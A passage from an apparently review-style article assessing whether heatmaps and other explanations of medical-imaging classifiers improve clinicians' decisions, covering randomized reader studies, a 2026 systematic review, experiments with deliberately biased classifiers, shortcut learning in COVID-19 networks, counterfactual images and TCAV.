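For the radiologists this is 0.9 · 9.7 − 0.1 · 6.9, a gain of 8.0 points. With the same r and w, the heatmaps would do harm on any group of films where the classifier was right less than about 42% of the time. Even a classifier that is accurate overall can have such groups, for example if it relies on a shortcut that fails on films from one machine. A hospital needs to know r and w separately, because the average can improve even when radiologists accept more of the classifier's mistakes.

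Neither experiment tested whether the heatmaps had to be faithful. Testing this would require a third group, shown heatmaps that look real but do not depend on the classifier, such as the output of an edge detector. If that group improved as much as the group with real heatmaps, the explanation of the classifier would have contributed nothing to the improvement.

### Experiments with other specialists

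*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* describes another, much smaller randomized comparison. Thirty-one medical geneticists diagnosed 18 photographs of faces, first unaided and then with a classifier's predictions. Eighteen geneticists saw only the predictions, and the other 13 also saw two kinds of explanation. Accuracy rose by 5.6 points with predictions alone and by 3.1 points with explanations added, but the difference was not significant. When the classifier was wrong, accuracy fell by about 21 points in both groups. The explanations seemed to make geneticists less confident in these cases, but those geneticists were no better at avoiding the wrong diagnosis. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

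In *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short*, Gomez, Breininger and colleagues (2024) asked 87 optometrists how urgently patients needed to see a glaucoma specialist. Each optometrist judged five cases without advice and then five in each of the other conditions, which came in random order. One condition listed the three most influential features according to SHAP. Another showed a scorecard from a transparent model that gave the same recommendations for these cases.

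| | Accuracy | Agreement with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 51% | |
| Advice alone | 58% | 77% |
| Advice with SHAP features | 60% | 92% |
| Advice with scorecard | 62% | 85% |

Advice improved accuracy, but the differences among the three kinds of advice were not significant. The advice was right in 80% of cases, so the optometrists would have done much better by always accepting it. They followed wrong advice significantly more often when it came with SHAP features than when it came alone, but Gomez and colleagues urge caution about this result because each condition contained only one wrong recommendation.

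The reported averages also imply that agreement with correct advice rose only from about 71% to 75% with SHAP features. The explanations may therefore have persuaded the optometrists most when the advice was wrong. The optometrists didn't report greater trust in the explained advice, so a questionnaire about trust would not have detected the problem. Only 2.3% of them preferred advice without an explanation.

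*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) found that dermatologists diagnosed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, slightly more accurately when a classifier's diagnosis came with an explanation. Seventy-six dermatologists each judged 16 images with only the diagnosis, then judged the same images at least two weeks later with the explanation as well. Their average balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. Each image was worth 6.25 percentage points, so the average gain was less than half an extra correct image per dermatologist. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

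Chanda and colleagues trained the classifier on dermatologists' annotations, so that it predicted features dermatologists look for as well as the diagnosis. To explain a diagnosis, it named a feature and outlined where that feature appeared. The experiment is therefore better evidence for teaching a network the experts' own concepts than for explaining an ordinary network afterwards, for example with heatmaps.

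The explanations always came in the second phase, which is a weakness of the design. Chanda and colleagues argue that physicians remember medical images poorly, but the studies they cite concern radiology. Dermatologists may also have improved with practice, without remembering any particular image. The gain was significant among the 51 dermatologists who took part by webcam, but not among the 25 who took part on site. The estimated gains were similar, at 3.2 and 2.3 points, and the on-site group may have been too small for the gain to reach significance.

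Clinicians' accuracy fell in an experiment that gave them increasingly detailed explanations of an AI system's advice. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, asked 28 clinicians to classify breast images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians classified the first ten images without advice, then saw the system's answer in the next series. In later series the system added a probability for each class, then the tumour's estimated location, and finally areas of high and low confidence within that location. Accuracy was about 74% both with the answer alone and with the probabilities, but about 7 percentage points lower once the system added the location. Clinicians also took longer with the most detailed version than with the answer alone, and found it harder to understand.

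Extra detail may have distracted the clinicians, but they all saw the versions in the same order, so they may also have grown tired. The tumour locations came from a network that outlines tumours, and a different network made the classification, so the outlines didn't necessarily show what the classification depended on. Rezaeian and colleagues' experiment gives good reason to test additional detail before giving it to clinicians, but it can't establish that faithful explanations make decisions worse.

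The timing of an explanation may matter too. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) studied eight professionals who mark brief disruptions of sleep in overnight recordings. They received opaque or transparent help from a neural network, either from the start or as a check on their finished work. When they used the help as a check, the transparent version improved their median performance at marking individual events by about 30% over the opaque one.

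The transparent version combined attributions with several other aids, including the network's confidence at each moment and the threshold for reporting a disruption. A sleep specialist could use the confidence curve to find doubtful events without looking at the attributions, so the experiment doesn't show which part helped. Kraft and colleagues also measured performance against the clinical standard they had used to train the network, which favours people who follow the network. The transparent version took longer to use, but seven of the eight professionals were willing to adopt the system with few or no changes.

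### Heatmaps in a working emergency department

Participants in these experiments had to answer every case and knew that researchers were studying them. In both of Senoner and colleagues' experiments, 14% of the images showed a defect or lesion, more than the experts would normally encounter. Physicians with real patients have other information and can ignore the software.

Ud Din and colleagues describe a study that put a network with Grad-CAM heatmaps into the routine work of an emergency department. Forty-five physicians received its predictions while they interpreted chest X-rays for COVID-19. The network was highly accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. The study can't isolate the effect of the heatmaps, because the physicians received them together with the predictions.

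Other departments may have different results. Ud Din and colleagues call this study the only real-time deployment in their review, but they also place three other studies at the same level of clinical realism. One of those reported significantly better diagnoses across three medical centres. A hospital that wants to know whether heatmaps help its own physicians would do best to introduce the classifier with heatmaps for some and without them for others.

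### The 2026 review of 51 studies

Ud Din and colleagues searched for research published up to November 2025 and found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical-imaging AI. They classified the results of the studies that measured each outcome directly:

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understandability | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
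| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Clinical usefulness | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Clear preference for a method | 18 | 14 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The 23 positive results for decisions overstate the evidence that explanations themselves improve decisions, because some of these studies compared explained advice with no advice. The review counts the study of 35 neurosurgeons as positive, although nearly all of their gain came from the predictions.

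Most of the studies were also small, with a median of 10 clinicians. Ud Din and colleagues automatically rated any study with fewer than 10 as having a high risk of bias. They rated 31 studies as high risk, 13 as moderate and only eight as low. These ratings add up to 52, so at least one number must be wrong, but it is still clear that few studies had a low risk of bias.

The eight low-risk studies are much less favourable than the table. Heatmaps did not significantly help the neurosurgeons, the breast-cancer clinicians became less accurate when given more detail, and the emergency physicians did not change their diagnoses. The review also seems to count the experiment with 31 geneticists among the eight. It cites that experiment for favourable opinions of the tool, but explanations did not significantly improve the geneticists' diagnoses either. The other four studies focused on outcomes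 such as comprehension, satisfaction and perceived usefulness. None of the eight showed that heatmaps improve clinicians' decisions more than the advice alone does.

However, a low-risk rating doesn't remove every doubt, since the breast-cancer study received one despite showing everyone the versions in the same order. The eight low-risk studies also don't include Senoner and colleagues' experiment with 113 radiologists, which used random assignment and found a benefit, so a reader who relied only on those eight would be too pessimistic about heatmaps.

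Only six studies directly tested safety, meaning whether explanations make clinicians less likely to accept wrong advice. Some of them deliberately included wrong predictions. In one study with a negative result, ten clinicians followed the classifier 86% of the time, even on cases it had misclassified. Both positive results came from designs that had clinicians compare similar cases or weigh evidence for and against a diagnosis.

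These safety studies are too few to support a precise estimate, but their results are far less favourable than the ratings of trust and usefulness. Both can be true because an explanation that makes all advice more convincing can earn high ratings while also increasing over-reliance.

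## Testing experts with a faulty classifier

One argument for heatmaps is that they safeguard against faulty classifiers. If the pneumonia network had learned to respond to a marker in the corner of the film, the physician would see colour on the marker and disregard the network's output of 0.84. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make their models' logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. A classifier's ordinary errors are a poor test of this safeguard, because nobody knows why they occurred or whether the heatmap shows the reason. Some researchers therefore deliberately give the classifier a fault that they understand.

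### Planting a fault

For the pneumonia network, the procedure could go like this:

1. Paste a marker onto every training film labelled pneumonia, and train the network on the altered films.
2. Add the marker to new films that the network classifies as clear. If most of them switch to pneumonia, the network depends on the marker.
3. Compute heatmaps for films with the marker, and check that they colour it.
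4. Have physicians judge patients without advice, with the faulty network's advice, and with both the advice and a heatmap.

If the heatmaps don't colour the marker, physicians who miss the fault may have had nothing to notice. If they do, the results give two differences:

damage = accuracy without advice − accuracy with faulty advice

rescue = accuracy with faulty advice and heatmap − accuracy with faulty advice alone

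If explanations were a perfect safeguard, they would undo all the damage done by the faulty classifier, because physicians who recognized the fault would ignore its advice and judge the patient on their own.

Researchers can also plant the fault in the explanation. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, the team gave clinicians an AI system's insulin doses with shuffled explanations, which paired each patient feature with another feature's contribution, and did not tell them about the shuffling. This design tests whether clinicians read explanations critically, but not whether they can find a fault in the model.

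### Biased advice about respiratory failure

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an experiment with deliberately faulty classifiers in the medical journal JAMA. In it, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states read nine short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each description included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The participants judged the likelihood of each of three conditions: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term narrowing of the airways.

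According to The Hospitalist, clinicians first saw two vignettes without advice, then six with a model's predictions, and finally one with the opinion of an imaginary colleague. Miliard explains in *JAMA research* that three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from deliberately biased ones. Clinicians were randomly assigned to see the predictions with heatmaps (226) or without (231).

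One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or older. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. The team had trained the network behind these maps to predict age, but presented it to the clinicians as a pneumonia detector. The highlighting on the bones therefore fairly reflected what the network used.

AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports the clinicians' accuracy in each condition:

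| | Accuracy | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 73.0% | |
| Standard advice alone | 75.9% | +2.9 points |
| Standard advice with heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 points |
| Biased advice alone | 61.7% | −11.3 points |
| Biased advice with heatmap | 63.9% | −9.1 points |

The faulty classifier's advice lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Adding heatmaps recovered 2.2 of those points, about a fifth, and this recovery was not statistically significant. The heatmaps may still have a small real benefit, but they clearly failed as a safeguard. Standard advice with heatmaps raised accuracy by 4.4 points, but the heatmaps contributed only 1.5 of them.

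Most of the added errors were diagnoses of conditions that the patients did not have, as one would expect if clinicians followed a model that classifies nearly everyone over 80 as having pneumonia. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team made the faults obvious on purpose, with the colour entirely on areas unrelated to the disease. A shortcut inside the lung, such as a tube that doctors insert only in very sick patients, would be harder to spot.

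The result doesn't show why the heatmaps failed. Some clinicians may not have looked at them, and others may have taken colour on the collarbones for a broken explanation or a sign of disease. The experiment was an online survey with no real patients, and three biased predictions are too few for anyone to notice that the advice follows the patient's age.

### Other experiments with wrong advice

In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) tested 92 radiologists on 15 mammograms. The radiologists rated each breast on the standard five-point scale of suspicion. Eight of the 30 AI suggestions they could consult were wrong, six by one point and two by two. They gave the right rating 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. When they didn't open the suggestion, they were right 61% of the time.

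One group of radiologists could see only the suggestions, a second could also open a heatmap, and a third could open both a heatmap and a chart of case attributes such as the shape of a mass and the patient's age. Errors did not differ significantly between the groups, although the radiologists opened the heatmap in 83% of the cases where they could, often before looking at the suggestion. They looked at the chart for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases.

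This is good evidence that wrong suggestions mislead radiologists, but weaker evidence about explanations. The team wrote the suggestions without using a classifier, and a senior radiologist drew the heatmaps over the areas most likely to look diseased. A heatmap therefore could not expose a fault in the reasoning behind a suggestion. The 92 radiologists were also spread over seven groups, about 13 in each, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

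Wrong advice alone can greatly increase experts' errors. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, radiologists looking for lung cancer on chest X-rays missed 2.7% of abnormal cases without AI. When the AI wrongly reported that nothing was there, they missed between 20.7% and 33.0%, depending on the experimental condition. To be a safeguard here, an explanation would have to prevent many of these additional misses.

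Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, used the eye-tracking simulation described earlier to examine whether physicians consult explanations when advice looks dangerous. Nineteen intensive-care physicians treated a mannequin for sepsis in a simulation suite and received safe or unsafe recommendations about fluids and a drug that raises blood pressure. The advice screen drew an average of 962 gaze fixations in unsafe scenarios and 704 in safe ones, a significant difference.

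Nearly all the extra attention went to the recommendation. Each type of explanation attracted an average of 94 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe, but the study was too small to tell whether that difference was real. The physicians did not simply adopt the unsafe advice, since their final doses of the drug differed from it by an average of 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.04 for the safe advice. An intensive-care physician knows what a reasonable dose is and can reject a wild one without asking how the software arrived at it. Physicians cannot reject a pneumonia score of 0.84 in this way, because the number is never absurd on its face.

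### Whether training would help

Two-thirds of the participants in the JAMA experiment did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, and only 31.6% had used a clinical decision support tool before. The experiment didn't test whether clinicians who knew more would have read the heatmaps differently, and evidence from elsewhere gives little reason to think they would.

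Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues showed some of their radiologists a video about the pitfalls of medical AI before they started. Others saw a video about its promise, one about both, or none. The videos didn't identify which suggestions were wrong, and they made no significant difference to the radiologists' errors. Earlier experience with AI tools made no significant difference either.

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) again studied respiratory failure, testing 259 clinicians with a model's own mistakes instead of planted ones. The clinicians saw no explanations. The researchers selected predictions that were potentially harmful, about nine in ten of which were wrong. On these, the model's advice reduced the share of correct treatment decisions from 62% to 50%. The share fell by 9 percentage points for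 clinicians who had used decision support before and by 12 for those who had not. It fell by 10 points for physicians and by 18 for nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who train for less time.

These comparisons were exploratory, and the team didn't test whether the differences were significant. The experienced users were also older and more often physicians, so the three-point advantage may be unrelated to their experience with AI. Even if experience helps, the experienced clinicians still lost most of what the others lost.

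In the same study, some clinicians saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the selected predictions. This raised accuracy to 55%, but they failed to treat 42% of the conditions that needed treatment, compared with 31% when they worked without AI. They may have read the message as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had all ticked a box confirming that the model might or might not have predicted the condition. If clinicians can misinterpret one short message after such an instruction, a brief lesson on heatmaps may not help much.

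Longer training might help, but Ud Din and colleagues found no study that followed clinicians over time to see whether they learn when to rely on a classifier that comes with explanations. More specific training would tell people which fault to look for.

### Faults that nobody is looking for

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues compared known and unknown faults. They trained networks to estimate bone age from X-rays of hands, to grade arthritis from X-rays of knees, and to recognize dog breeds. To make some networks faulty, they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. For example, they added the tag to every hand X-ray in the pre-puberty class.

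They then added the same feature to clean images that the network had assigned to other classes. A network counted as faulty if more than 85% of these images switched to the class that went with the feature, and as sound if, for every feature and class, fewer than 10% switched.

If the engineer knows about the tag, she can compute a heatmap for a tagged image and check whether it highlights the tag. Adebayo and colleagues measured how closely such heatmaps resembled an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. On their scale, 1 means identical, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate similarity, and anything above 0.75 is high. They made the same comparison for networks without the fault, which don't use the tag.

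| Method | Hands, faulty network | Hands, sound network | Dogs, faulty network | Dogs, sound network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The heatmaps colour the tag in the faulty networks, but they also colour it in networks that don't use it. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient's maps looked slightly more like the ideal map when the network was sound than when it was faulty. Guided Backprop has the highest scores, but its maps barely changed when Adebayo's earlier team destroyed a network's weights, and a method that traces sharp edges will colour a tag in any network. A coloured marker is therefore a reason to test whether the network relies on it, but doesn't prove that it does.

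A blurred background is harder to find even for someone who knows about it. For the hand X-rays, the similarity to the ideal map was between 0.13 and 0.21.

An engineer who doesn't know about the tag may look only at clean images, which have no tag for a heatmap to highlight. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps of clean images don't reveal the fault. Their results are less clear than that, because for three of the four methods, the faulty and sound networks' maps of the same clean hand X-ray differed, with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39. But someone checking a single network has no sound one to compare it with, and wouldn't know which difference to look for.

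*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some explanations may be effective against unknown faults, and proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task. Such a score can show that a fault leaves a trace in the explanations, but not whether a person would notice it.

Adebayo and colleagues put that question to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The participants rated how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). A random half learned beforehand that the classifier might rely on irrelevant features. Besides SmoothGrad, the team tested a display of influential training images and TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a class responds to a concept the user has chosen. These were the median ratings:

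| | Sound, not warned | Faulty, not warned | Sound, warned | Faulty, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only warned participants with TCAV gave the faulty classifier a median rating below the middle of the scale. Somebody has to choose which concept TCAV tests, so its success depends on their having thought of the tag. Explanations helped somewhat even without a warning. Unwarned participants rated the faulty classifier 3 with SmoothGrad and 4 without any explanation, and the effect was statistically significant. SmoothGrad made them more doubtful, but not enough to reject the classifier. The participants were not domain experts, and a radiologist might find a hospital tag on an X-ray more suspicious than the participants found a tag on a photograph of a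 dog.

### Shortcuts in COVID-19 classifiers

Explanations have also exposed faults that nobody planted. Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020, final version 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way and investigated what the networks had learned.

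The training films without COVID-19 came from the collection that CheXNet had used, all from one American hospital. The 408 films with COVID-19 came from a public repository of images copied from scientific publications and websites. The networks could therefore use any visible difference between the two sources as a shortcut for detecting COVID-19. They lost half of their predictive performance on films from other hospitals.

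Heatmaps suggested reasons for the classifier's faults. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they frequently highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, arrows, the edges of the image and the outline of the heart. The team also trained a generative network to make X-rays without COVID-19 resemble X-rays with it, and vice versa. The altered X-rays had cloudier or clearer lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they also often had different side markers and borders.

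Neither kind of picture proved that the classifiers used the markers, so DeGrave and colleagues tested this directly. When they swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative film, the classifiers' output for each film shifted towards the class its new marker came from. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of a film also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, because patients lay or stood differently in the two collections.

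They argue that testing a classifier in new hospitals cannot replace this kind of investigation. Their networks could recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both of the data sets they used. If either happens to correlate with COVID-19 in several hospitals, a classifier can rely on it and still pass an external test.

In a later study, *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, heatmaps highlighted the lower lungs but also heart-monitor wires, breathing tubes and written annotations. The study calls the wires, tubes and annotations only possible shortcuts. That caution is right, because heatmaps often highlight a tag that doesn't affect the network's output.

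In a 2023 study, DeGrave, Lee and other colleagues examined five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lesions that resemble it. Software altered skin images so that a classifier changed its answer, and dermatologists described the changes to the images in medical terms. The classifiers relied partly on features that dermatologists use, such as the pattern of pigment in the lesion, and partly on the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. Dermatologists were needed to judge which differences were medically relevant, though an engineer could have seen that the images differed.

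### Auditing a classifier and deciding about a patient

The dermatologists were auditing classifiers, while the clinicians in the JAMA experiment were deciding about patients. An auditor wants to know what the classifier depends on in general and can examine many images. Suppose the marker appears on 5% of films. The chance of finding at least one among n films is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

This is 5% for one film, 64% for 20 films, and over 99% for 100 films. The auditor can also compare the marked films and notice that they all have high scores. She can then have an engineer remove the marker and run the network again.

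A physician seeing a patient has one film to read and little time. The radiologists in the mammogram study spent an average of 1.3 minutes per case, and the intensive-care physicians spent about five minutes per scenario. In an editorial on the JAMA experiment, quoted by AuntMinnie, Rohan Khera and colleagues expected the usual time pressure of clinical work to make clinicians' errors worse.

Spotting the fault also helps the physician less than it helps the auditor, who can stop the hospital from using the network at all. If the physician realizes that the network responds to age, she has good reason to ignore its score, but an 85-year-old patient may well have pneumonia anyway, so she still has to make the diagnosis from the symptoms and the X-ray.

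Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, make a similar distinction. They accept that explanation tools are useful for debugging, but oppose using them to win the trust of people who rely on a model's answers. They would have domain experts verify those answers instead.

The evidence for this division is only suggestive, because no experiment here gave the same fault and the same explanations to experts in both roles. Published audits are also a favourable sample, because an audit that overlooks a shortcut produces nothing to publish. The 200 people who rated the dog classifier were in effect auditing it, mostly without success. DeGrave and colleagues could alter images to test a suspicion and knew that their classifier did worse at another hospital, but the raters had neither advantage.

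A hospital also can't leave everything to auditors, because they can examine only the films they have, and a new scanner may add a marker that appears on none of them. The physician will probably be the first to see that marker highlighted in an explanation. She can't tell from one film whether the network depends on it, but she can report it to an engineer who can find out.

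## Choosing another kind of explanation

A heatmap shows which parts of the film the network's output is sensitive to, but the physician must guess what the network responds to there. Other post-hoc explanations try to identify this by redrawing the film so that the classification changes, measuring the influence of a medical concept, retrieving similar patients, or giving a reason in words. Clinicians have tested these alternatives much less often than heatmaps. Of the 51 studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, 37 used attributions (such as heatmaps), 11 used examples (including redrawn images), and 6 used concepts.

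Unlike gradients, several of the alternatives use a second neural network to draw the image or write the sentence, and nobody can follow that network's computation either. Its output may be fluent and medically sensible but have little to do with the classifier.

### Redrawing the film

Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *GANterfactual*, produced counterfactual images for a network that sorts chest X-rays into pneumonia and healthy. They trained one generator network to redraw pneumonia films as healthy ones and another to do the reverse. Training lowers a loss with four parts:

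loss = realism + 10 · return + identity + flip

The realism part is high if a further network can tell the redrawn films from real ones. The return part is high if the opposite generator can't restore the original film, which discourages needless changes to the ribs or heart. The identity part penalizes changes to films that already belong to the target class. Only the last part involves the classifier, C:

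flip = ‖C(G(x)) − (0, 1)‖²

G(x) is the film redrawn as healthy, and the classifier C returns the probabilities that the redrawn film shows pneumonia and that it is healthy. This part is 1.41 if the pneumonia probability is still 0.84, and 0.02 if it falls to 0.10.

The physician can then compare the two films. If a hazy patch has cleared, she can judge whether such a patch is a good reason to suspect pneumonia. If a corner marker has also changed, she has reason to suspect a shortcut, as DeGrave and colleagues did when their generator altered the side markers on COVID-19 films.

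### Feeding the redrawn film back to the classifier

A generator trained only on two sets of films learns how the sets differ, which may not be what the classifier uses to tell them apart. Mertes and colleagues tested this by running the classifier on redrawn versions of 2,972 test films. The classification changed for only 37.75% of them without the flip part of the loss, compared with 94.68% with it. Without the flip part, most of the redrawn images would have been false explanations, because they were supposed to show the opposite class but the classifier put them in the same class as before.

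This check takes one extra run of the classifier per film, so a hospital could check every film and withhold the images that fail. Nearly all the films labelled healthy changed class, but about one in eight of those labelled pneumonia did not, and so failed.

Passing the check shows that the classifier gives the redrawn film a different answer, but not which change was responsible. The generator may have cleared a patch, darkened the background and softened the heart's outline, when one of these changes would have been enough. The decisive change may even be invisible. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) altered a photograph imperceptibly so that a network classified it as a zebra with 99% confidence. A generator that trains against a classifier could exploit the same weakness, clearing the patch so that the film looks healthy while adding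 a faint pattern elsewhere that changes the classification.

An engineer can help determine whether the visible clearing changed the classification by copying only the cleared patch into the original film and running the classifier again. Slightly blurring the combined image would remove many faint patterns, so if the classification stays changed after blurring, that is better evidence that the visible clearing matters. Even then, the image shows one way to change the classification, and there may be others.

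### An experiment with 118 lay people

Mertes and colleagues randomly assigned 118 people recruited online to see counterfactual images, LIME heatmaps, or heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the network's output among its units, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share. The participants guessed how the network had classified 12 X-rays, half of which it had misclassified. The counterfactual group guessed more accurately than either heatmap group, by about one and a half standard deviations, and was more satisfied with the explanations. It also trusted the system more than the LRP group did, but not significantly more than the LIME group.

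The guessing task favoured counterfactuals. A participant who saw the lungs become clearer in the redrawn film could infer that the network had classified the original as pneumonia, without understanding anything else about the network. The heatmaps gave no such clue. The participants' written answers are better evidence of understanding. When asked what the network pays attention to, the counterfactual group more often mentioned cloudiness in the lungs, while the heatmap group often named organs or regions.

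Only eight of the 118 participants had any experience in health care, but Ud Din and colleagues count all of them as clinicians and treat the experiment as the strongest evidence for explanations by example. *Evidence-based XAI* (Famiglini, Campagner and colleagues, 2024) ranks experiments with lay people below every kind of experiment with practitioners. The difference matters here because the lesson that helped the participants most was that pneumonia looks cloudy, which physicians already know.

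Mertes and colleagues warn that experts may find the images exaggerated, because the loss pushes the classifier to be certain of the opposite class. Replacing the target (0, 1) with, say, (0.49, 0.51) should give subtler changes, but they had not tested this thoroughly.

### Measuring a concept with TCAV

Kim and colleagues designed TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, so that a specialist can ask about a property in her own vocabulary. To test whether the pneumonia network responds to hazy patches, an engineer would do the following:

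1. Collect films with hazy patches and a set of random films. For some concepts, Kim and colleagues needed only 30 images.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the values at one of its inner layers.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of values. The direction at right angles to its boundary, v, is the concept activation vector.
4. For each film labelled pneumonia, compute how the pneumonia score changes when the layer's values move slightly in that direction.
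5. Count the films for which the score rises.

If f(x) is the layer's values for film x, and h is the rest of the network, which turns those values into a score, the fourth step computes

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

and the fifth gives

TCAV score = (pneumonia films with S(x) > 0) / (all pneumonia films)

Suppose the layer has only two values, v is (0.6, 0.8), and the gradient for one film is (2, −0.5). Then S is 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8, and the film counts. If 90 films in 100 count, the TCAV score is 0.9. A film with S = 0.001 counts as much as one with S = 0.8, so this score doesn't mean that haziness has a large effect.

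Even a random set of images yields a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with different random images, typically 500 times, and discard the concept unless the scores differ significantly from 0.5.

"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For grade 1, TCAV gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade. The network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, and the score suggested a cause. A doctor consulted for the paper said she would like to tell the model to give the aneurysms less weight at grade 1.

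A TCAV result depends heavily on the images that define the concept. If all the hazy films came from one hospital, v might represent that hospital's scanner instead of haziness. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends checking the concept on new examples from other sites and scanners, and adding control concepts that should have no influence. The review also notes that TCAV assumes that, inside the network, a flat boundary can separate the concept from everything else, which may be false. Because the score describes a whole class of films, it is more useful to someone auditing the network than to a physician with one patient.

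### Five gastroenterologists and an overlooked instrument

*Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection* (Storås, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) compares Grad-CAM, TCAV and concept relevance propagation (CRP) on a network that classifies endoscopy images as normal or abnormal. CRP produces a separate heatmap for each of the network's internal feature maps, on the assumption that each feature map stands for one concept.

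Five experienced gastroenterologists judged the results. Three liked the Grad-CAM heatmaps, three liked the TCAV scores and two liked the CRP heatmaps, which several found too complicated for clinical use. Each named a different preference, and one wanted no explanations during procedures. Their answers don't show that gastroenterologists preferred concepts to gradients, and five people would be too few to establish it, although Ud Din and colleagues cite the study as showing this.

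The study is more informative about whether the explanations were right. TCAV scored polyps as important to the network and instruments, such as the insertion tube, as unimportant. A doctor would hope for this, since an instrument is not a sign of health or disease, and the gastroenterologists thought the scores matched their expectations. However, CRP suggested that the network associated instruments with normal images.

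Storås and colleagues tested this by pasting insertion tubes into images that had none. Accuracy on abnormal images fell from 94.3% to 78.3%, while accuracy on normal images rose slightly. Some of the fall could be due to pasted tubes hiding parts of lesions, but the result still gives good reason to think that the network responds to instruments and that the TCAV scores, though plausible, were wrong on this point.

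### Three studies of prostate MRI

Ud Din and colleagues describe three studies in which radiologists judged different explanations for the same task, finding prostate cancer on magnetic resonance images. In one, ten radiologists rated attribution methods poorly for trust, clarity and usefulness, mainly because the maps highlighted the wrong places. In a companion study, also with ten radiologists, attributions did not improve lesion detection. In the third, seven radiologists used interactive explanations based on concepts, with positive results for understanding, trust and the accuracy of their scores on the standard scale of suspicion.

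*Clinical readiness of artificial intelligence in urology and andrology* reports that non-expert readers took 58 seconds less with an interactive explainable model, which is probably the same one.

Ud Din and colleagues conclude that the type of explanation matters at least as much as having one. The three studies are consistent with that but don't establish it. Besides using concepts, the third study had its own design and let radiologists interact with the explanation. The two unfavourable studies share most of their authors and may not be independent. Seven readers are also very few, because if an explanation had no effect and each reader was equally likely to improve or get worse, six or more would still improve about one time in 16. A convincing test would give the same radiologists the same network's advice, with attributions on some scans and concepts on others.

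*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* suggests that different explanations may expose different errors. In interviews about a cancer-staging system, radiologists could use one type of explanation to verify individual lesions and catch local mistakes, but not to check the logic of the staging. They most trusted the type that followed clinical reasoning, though it took more mental effort.

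### Similar past cases

To find similar cases, software compares the values that two films produce in a late layer of the network:

distance(x, z) = ‖f(x) − f(z)‖

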